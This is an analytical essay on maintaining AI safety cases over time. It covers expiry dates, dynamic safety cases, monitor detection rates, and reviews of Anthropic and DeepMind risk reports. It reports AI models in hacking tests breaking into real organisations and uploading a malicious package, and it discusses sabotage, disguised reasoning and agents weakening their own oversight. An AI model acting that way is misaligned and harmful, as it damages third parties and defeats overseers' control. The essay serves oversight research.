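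Outside sources can provide an independent check, but their quality varies widely. Two of the three organisations in the first report had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them (it had not yet reached the third), so a developer relying on victims' reports would have learned nothing from those two. By contrast, when one of the models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour.

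Commercial pressure affects the last day of the budget, since managers may ignore the shutdown protocol when following it would lose them customers. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. That speed is reassuring, but stopping a test is much cheaper than withdrawing a product.

The developer can't observe that decision in advance, but it can look at how managers handle smaller ones. It could record what share of triggers led to the stated response on time, and how often somebody raised a threshold after a result had crossed it. A company that has repeatedly granted itself extensions will probably do so again in an emergency. These records are only indirect evidence, and managers who know about them may behave well until the stakes are high. Barrett and colleagues propose an independent authority to oversee shutdown decisions, which seems better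 than relying on any indicator, because a manager's refusal to shut down a dangerous model would come too late to serve as a warning.

### What to do when tracking isn't possible

An assumption that nobody can observe still calls for a conscious decision, as Bloomfield and Rushby require for any residual doubt.

A wider margin is the simplest choice when the developer can estimate how bad the failure might be. If detection could take 21 days, the developer can plan for 27 and try to show that the damage would still be tolerable. The cyber template's conservative pass marks apply the same idea. A margin helps little when the safety case has missed a risk model, because nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

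An expiry date works even if nobody notices that anything has changed. Suppose experts think an assumption has a 5% chance of failing each month, and the developer will tolerate up to a 20% chance that it has already failed. The safety case should then expire after four months, when the chance is 18.5%, because after five it would be almost 23%. The monthly figure is a guess, so the date is approximate. The main advantage of an expiry date is that the model goes out of use unless someone justifies keeping it, whereas a shutdown protocol keeps the model in use until someone is willing to stop it. This advantage disappears if renewal becomes a formality, so whoever approves the renewal should not also be responsible for selling the product.

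For completeness claims, the best substitute is probably a regular challenge by outsiders, who may think of routes to harm that the developer overlooked. After its incidents, Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. It was useful almost immediately, because Anthropic's staff found the missed transcripts while preparing material for METR. But when a challenger finds nothing, as when a monitor raises no alerts, it is unclear whether there was nothing to find or the check missed it. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by leaving a known flaw in place and seeing whether the challenger finds it.

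Sometimes the developer can redesign the system so that the case no longer needs the assumption. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Without that isolation, safety depends on somebody quickly noticing that a model is attacking a real company, and in Anthropic's incidents this took months. Isolation makes safety depend mainly on the test machines being unable to reach the internet, which a script can check every hour.

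## Tracking assumptions as models change

If a safety case depends on a test machine being isolated, an hourly script can detect that the machine has come online. Somebody then has to find every claim that relied on the isolation and decide which evidence still counts and whether people may keep using the model. With an ordinary safety case, this means rereading the whole document. A dynamic safety case links its claims to data from the running system in advance, so staff can see which parts of the argument a change affects.

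### From aviation to frontier AI

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the idea with an example from aviation. Through-life assurance means keeping the safety argument up to date from a system's design until its retirement. Habli's slides based on that paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, illustrate the need for this with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, first as printed and then with pilots' annotations. A safety argument that relies on the printed procedure may no longer quite match what crews do.

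The method has four steps: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Engineers identify the doubtful points in the argument and connect each one to something they can measure, such as the density of air traffic. They collect data on it and analyse whether it has crossed a threshold and how far that lowers confidence in the claims above. Then they respond by changing the system, the argument or both. They write some of the responses in advance as update rules. Habli gives two examples, which in simplified form are

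traffic density ≥ n → remove the parts of the argument that assumed less traffic

confidence in claim X < n → give an engineer the urgent task of inspecting the evidence for X

Software can apply the first rule by itself, because the assumption has plainly failed. The second rule only triggers a review by a person. A developer of AI agents would need both. If an agent has a tool that is missing from the approved list, the software should immediately remove any branch of the safety case that relies on the list. If the agent passes one more awareness test than it did last month, an engineer should find out why.

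Later work automated more of these steps. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes software that connects a case to new evidence during design and use, and evaluates each claim through its indicators. *ACCESS* (2024) recommends converting only selected parts of a case and keeping the checking software from taking control of the system. This restriction makes sense for an aircraft, where cutting off a function in flight could cause an accident. Withdrawing an AI agent's permission to change code is much less dangerous, so automating that response seems worthwhile.

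Engineers also have to decide how quickly bad results should lower their confidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes two approaches. In one, operating data gradually revise an earlier probability. In the other, a bad result within a recent window refutes the claim immediately. Suppose a safety case requires a code monitor to have a detection rate of 90%, and the monitor caught 97 of 100 planted changes over the previous year but only 7 of 10 this month. The claim holds if all the tests are pooled, since 104 of 110 is 95%, but fails if only this month's 70% counts.

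If the coding agent changed at the start of the month, the recent figure is the relevant one, because the earlier hundred tests involved a different agent. But small samples produce false alarms. A monitor with a true detection rate of 95% would catch eight or fewer of ten planted changes about 9% of the time, so a monthly check would wrongly reject a true claim roughly once a year. Running more tests after each update would reduce these false alarms.

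Denney and Pai point out that in this line of work, including their own earlier work, a failed indicator shows which part of an argument no longer holds but not how much more dangerous the system has become. They want operators to be able to estimate the change in risk, work out which safeguards they can safely relax, and keep the system and its safety case consistent. They can estimate the change in risk for a taxiing aircraft because they have a numerical model of that risk. RobotCorp's formula for harm through product code would allow a similar estimate once somebody has measured its terms.

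A December 2024 proposal extended the approach to frontier AI with a dynamic safety case management system. Lee and colleagues describe several obstacles to using dynamic cases at that scale. Operating data may arrive faster than anyone can check them, and updating an argument automatically whenever an AI's behaviour changes takes a lot of computation. Developers also have no common standards for the data or the tools.

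The links are easiest to build for plain facts about the system, because a script can compare the model's version, tools and permissions with those in the case. When a script can't check a side-claim, such as whether a set of hacking tasks still represents real attacks, a link can only alert a person to review it after something relevant has changed.

### An update, step by step

Engineers call this change impact analysis. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) notes that they traditionally do it by hand. They check whether the evidence still supports its claims, whether the argument covers any new safety requirements, and whether the logic still holds. A change can make a claim false or meaningless. For example, "The on-call reviewer approves every change within a day" becomes meaningless if the company abolishes the role of on-call reviewer.

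Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write code and has a safety case for the agent. The table shows five changes that could happen in an ordinary month. The details are illustrative.

| What changed | Claims that depend on it | Evidence that expires | What to do before use continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the supplier releases a new version | The model lacks certain abilities; the monitor catches its sabotage | Ability scores, red-team results, detection rates | Rerun all three on the new version |
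| Tools: the agent gets a persistent memory | The model lacks situational awareness | Scores from runs without memory | Repeat the tests over several sessions with memory on |
| Permissions: the agent can edit test scripts | The agent cannot weaken its own oversight | Results from any test it can now alter | Withdraw the permission, or move the tests out of reach |
| Users: a second team adopts the agent | Staff can examine every alarm | Figures on reviewers' workload | Recount the alarms and add reviewers or limit use |
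| Threats: somebody publishes a new jailbreak | Red-teaming covered the attacks that matter | The success rate assumed for that kind of attack | Try the jailbreak on the present safeguards |

None of these changes invalidates the whole case. New weights don't change a robot's physical limits or invalidate the scores of human analysts who took the hacking tests. Reusing that evidence saves a lot of work, but it requires a record of which evidence supports which claim. Without one, the company must either rerun everything or guess which results still hold.

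When a company adds persistent memory to a model, it first records the change and keeps the memory switched off for real work. It then finds every claim that relies on tests without memory, marks that evidence as expired, and traces the argument upwards to check whether the top claim still has support. If it doesn't, the company reruns the tests with memory on. The company deploys the memory only if the results support the old claims, or if it can defend a narrower claim, such as one that requires staff to erase the memory every night.

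The company may still have missed a connection. For example, an agent that remembers its earlier work finishes tasks sooner and submits more code, so the monitor raises more alarms and the reviewers fall behind. Nobody would have linked the agent's memory to the reviewers' workload. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls such knock-on changes a "ripple effect" and says poorly structured documents make them hard to find. Better structure helps with the connections that the safety case's writers thought of. To catch the others, the company has to keep watching the workload figures even when nobody expects them to change.

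A change in users is particularly easy to overlook, because the software stays the same. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes how this brought down ASPEN, an online service where students practise programming. Its assurance case assumed that 100 students would submit assignments from home, with at most five using the service at once. The server failed when an instructor used ASPEN in a classroom and about 40 students connected together.

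The operator suspected bugs, and the developer found some, which misled everyone. It took three weeks to discover that traffic had grown too fast for the servers. According to the case, the servers could scale up to meet demand, but nobody had tested this claim and none of the reviewers had objected to it. They had revised the document about 30 times by then, so frequent revision was not enough. A count of simultaneous users, with a warning at five, would have revealed the cause on the first day.

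### RobotCorp's three-month claim

Barrett and colleagues include a rule for updates in their RobotCorp case. The top claim covers three months, and the coding agent may change in that time. The claim therefore applies to a configuration, which consists of the model version, the scaffold and the set of permissions. If any of these changes, for example if RobotCorp moves from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent can still propose code changes but loses permission to merge them into the product until the new configuration has passed the checks again. Barrett and colleagues compare this rule with UL 4600 and the car safety standard ISO 26262, which also require companies to revisit the case when they modify a system.

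The rule takes effect automatically, but revalidation takes time. Evidence about the old version doesn't carry over, so the company has to plant another 300 or so harmful changes each time to support a miss rate of 1%. If the supplier released a version every six weeks and the checks took two, a company that always switched at once would have merge rights for only four weeks in six. It would do better to keep using the old version until the new one passes, but that works only while the supplier keeps the old version available. Managers who want the new version will also press for shorter checks.

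The argument also depends on much that the three items in the configuration do not cover. RobotCorp could halve its number of reviewers or replace its code-checking tools without changing the model, scaffold or permissions. A supplier could also improve a model without changing its name, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish test results tied to an identified configuration, so that customers can manage such changes. Until suppliers do this, a customer could run a short fixed set of tests every day and treat the model as a new version if the scores jump without explanation.

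Taking away merge rights protects only the product code. An unvalidated version could still misuse its access to RobotCorp's finance systems. The case has a separate branch for this kind of harm, but Barrett and colleagues have not developed it in detail. It would be safer to give each new version a fresh account with almost no access and restore permissions one at a time.

Some updates require rechecking past work. If the checks reveal scheming after the code has merged, RobotCorp suspends the agent and removes everything the agent has contributed since the last verified baseline until someone has rechecked those contributions. RobotCorp also audits the products it has shipped and recalls them if necessary. A failed revalidation could justify a similar search even if nobody has found harmful code, since the previous version may have passed only because the earlier tests were easier.

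The executive who approves the agent also needs to know how a model update would affect the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose a test in which an expert describes an update in the middle of the three months, and the executive predicts in writing which claims would weaken or collapse before seeing the expert's answer. They have not yet tried the test on anyone, but it looks useful because an executive who can't answer is unlikely to notice when a real update has undermined the argument.

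### Safe until the next test?

Google DeepMind instead accounts for changes between tests by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, the level at which a model could pose severe risks. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that developers are deliberately improving some of the relevant abilities, including situational awareness.

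The assumption isn't careless, since leaving room for growth is the purpose of an alert threshold. Whether there is enough room depends on the rate of progress. If an ability doubles every D months and the company tests every T months, the alert threshold A has to satisfy

A × 2^(T/D) < L

where L is the critical level. Nobody has measured D for stealth, but AISI's revision of its doubling time for cyber tasks, from 8 months to 4.7, shows how much can go wrong. Suppose a company tests every six months. With a doubling time of 8 months, ability grows by a factor of 1.68 between tests, so the company might set its alert threshold at 59% of the critical level. If the doubling time is really 4.7 months, a model just below that threshold has successors that pass the critical level after three and a half months. By the next test they are 44% above it.

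A forecast based on past progress is especially weak when the company controls what drives that progress. DeepMind's managers know before anyone else whether they are about to train a model for longer tasks or give it a better memory. The reviewers want the safety case to include a sub-argument explaining which observed behaviour would invalidate it. It would be sensible to include planned changes as well, because the company can act on a plan before the new ability exists. For example, if the company decides to start training a model on long office tasks, it could run the next awareness test earlier.

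Buhl and colleagues' allowances for later improvement work much like an alert threshold, except that a model that exceeds them needs a new safety case. The developer has to keep measuring the gains to apply that rule, whereas DeepMind's assumption requires no measurement until the next scheduled test.

### The through-life criticism

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for frontier AI concentrate too much on the moment of release. They draw a comparison with aerospace, where engineers test how a bird strike affects an engine but don't base the whole safety argument on such tests. An aircraft is safe because of the decisions its designers made at every stage, and "when planes are tested they do not crash" would be a poor substitute for a record of those decisions. Feakins and colleagues object in particular to Clymer and colleagues limiting their framework to a "deployment window".

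The cases do provide for what happens after release. Besides Buhl and colleagues' allowances, Goemans and colleagues include a protocol for revising the cyber case, and in the misuse case by Clymer, Weinbaum and others, a red team keeps working for as long as the model is in use. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the literature mentions monitoring after release, so their complaint is partly about emphasis.

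However, most of these provisions are brief, and under Buhl and colleagues' rule a company would replace its safety case rather than update it. A company that starts again each time has to rediscover which assumptions matter, probably while a product team waits for permission to release. Maintaining one case would preserve that knowledge along with any old mistakes, which is a reason to have someone new read it occasionally.

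The criticism is strongest for the period before release. Some assumptions depend on how the developer trained the model, and no final test can fully replace a record of that training. For example, a developer may rely on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, which is informative only if training did not teach the model to disguise it. If engineers change the training method in March and the company starts its safety case in September, the assumption may have been false for six months before anybody writes it down. Feakins and colleagues cite choosing an architecture with less readable reasoning as an example of a risk that managers should consider before development begins.

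They also dislike a suggestion by Hilton and others to write a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. That objection seems too strict. Separate documents are manageable if each lists the assumptions it takes from the others, and a pretraining case would at least exist early enough to record the choice of method.

### What Anthropic publishes and METR reviews

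Anthropic has come closest to publishing a case that it revises regularly, although it calls the documents risk reports. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The full report was based largely on evidence up to 20 August (Anthropic, 2025), so that evidence was already ten weeks old when the report was published.

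Near the start of its review of the pilot, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing" for its assessment. This is a good way to begin a review, and the company could also use such a list to decide what to track afterwards. But METR could not publish the answers, so outsiders could not check later whether they were still true.

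The first regular edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February under the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. The report covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, which answers part of the through-life criticism. Its argument about sabotage makes four claims about the main model, Claude Opus 4.6:

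| Claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models and training gives little reason to expect dangerous goals | A new training method, or a model unlike its predecessors |
| Anthropic's assessment found no consistent dangerous goals | An incident that the assessment failed to predict |
| The model could not have undermined that assessment | Better performance on complex tasks, or better recognition of tests |
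| The model has limited ability to reason without showing it and to act on its own | Progress on long software tasks or in hidden reasoning |

The left column condenses Anthropic's claims, and the right column is an inference from the evidence listed under each claim. Anthropic supports the third claim partly by saying that the model is unreliable at complex tasks, and the fourth partly by citing the model's limits on long software tasks. A new model that handles long, complex work well would weaken both claims at once, and every developer is trying to improve at such work.

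Anthropic also says that its view of the risk depends on how models are used. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though this would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. This nearly specifies the conditions under which the low rating would no longer hold. The company could turn it into an indicator by recording what share of its technical work no person reviews.

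METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) promised another review if the public text changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. If the model's use changed but Anthropic did not update the text, this condition would not be met, even though the report's argument might no longer hold.

The same difficulty arose with the February report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI greatly speeds up technical progress. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that its claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier. METR was right to state the limit, but readers who wanted to know about the company's strongest announced model needed a different argument.

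METR also objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In February, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 far from able to automate all the necessary work. An indicator based on full automation would not trigger even if research at a half-automated laboratory was already progressing much faster than its overseers expected.

### What changed the August rating

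Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. It describes an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic has now formalised its argument about misalignment, which should make the assumptions easier to find. Anthropic also raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", a change that the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes to the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests.

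Anthropic found those incidents by searching its transcripts, which it began doing two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The letter adds that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The August report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the search began on 23 July. If OpenAI had disclosed its failure a month later, Anthropic might well have published the lower rating again while its own records contained evidence against it.

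Habli observes that accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find or analyse, or is low on somebody's list of priorities. When another company has an accident, a developer should therefore check its own systems for the same failure. This takes little effort, and it worked for Anthropic within a day or so.

The August report also revealed that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. The filters were probably already off for this traffic in February, when the company listed real-time filters among the protections for its stronger models. The February report mentioned exemptions for users whom staff had vetted, so it did not claim that every exchange passed through a filter. The assumption that all other exchanges are filtered suits a machine-checkable link well. Software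 could compare the number of exchanges that reach the model with the number that reach the filter, and any difference beyond the approved exemptions would show up on the first day.

Coverage of internal monitoring is harder to interpret. According to the blog post, roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's agents pass through a monitor at some point, and researchers examine about 50 sessions a week by hand. There are also simple ways to disable the monitoring, which the public version leaves out so that models don't learn them from training data. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anyone tracking the claim that internal monitoring works would need to follow the share of use it covers and the number of known weaknesses still unfixed, since the number of alarms doesn't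 measure either.

### Duties to update

Anthropic issues its reports at intervals set by its policy. In its April 2026 framework, Google also promises to periodically reassess models that reach a stated level of stealth and situational awareness. A regular schedule ensures that someone rechecks the assumptions even when nothing seems to have happened, but three to six months is a long time between checks when a new model can appear within two. The schedule therefore needs to be combined with a list of events that require an earlier update.

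The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to explain in a report why they consider a model's severe risks acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They also agree to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

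The requirement to list conditions is close to what DeepMind's reviewers asked for, but its value depends on how specific the companies are. A condition such as "a significant increase in capabilities" would satisfy a lenient reader and commit the company to very little. If the condition had been "more than 1% of exchanges bypass the biological weapons filter", the company would have had to make a decision about the contractor traffic as soon as anyone counted it.
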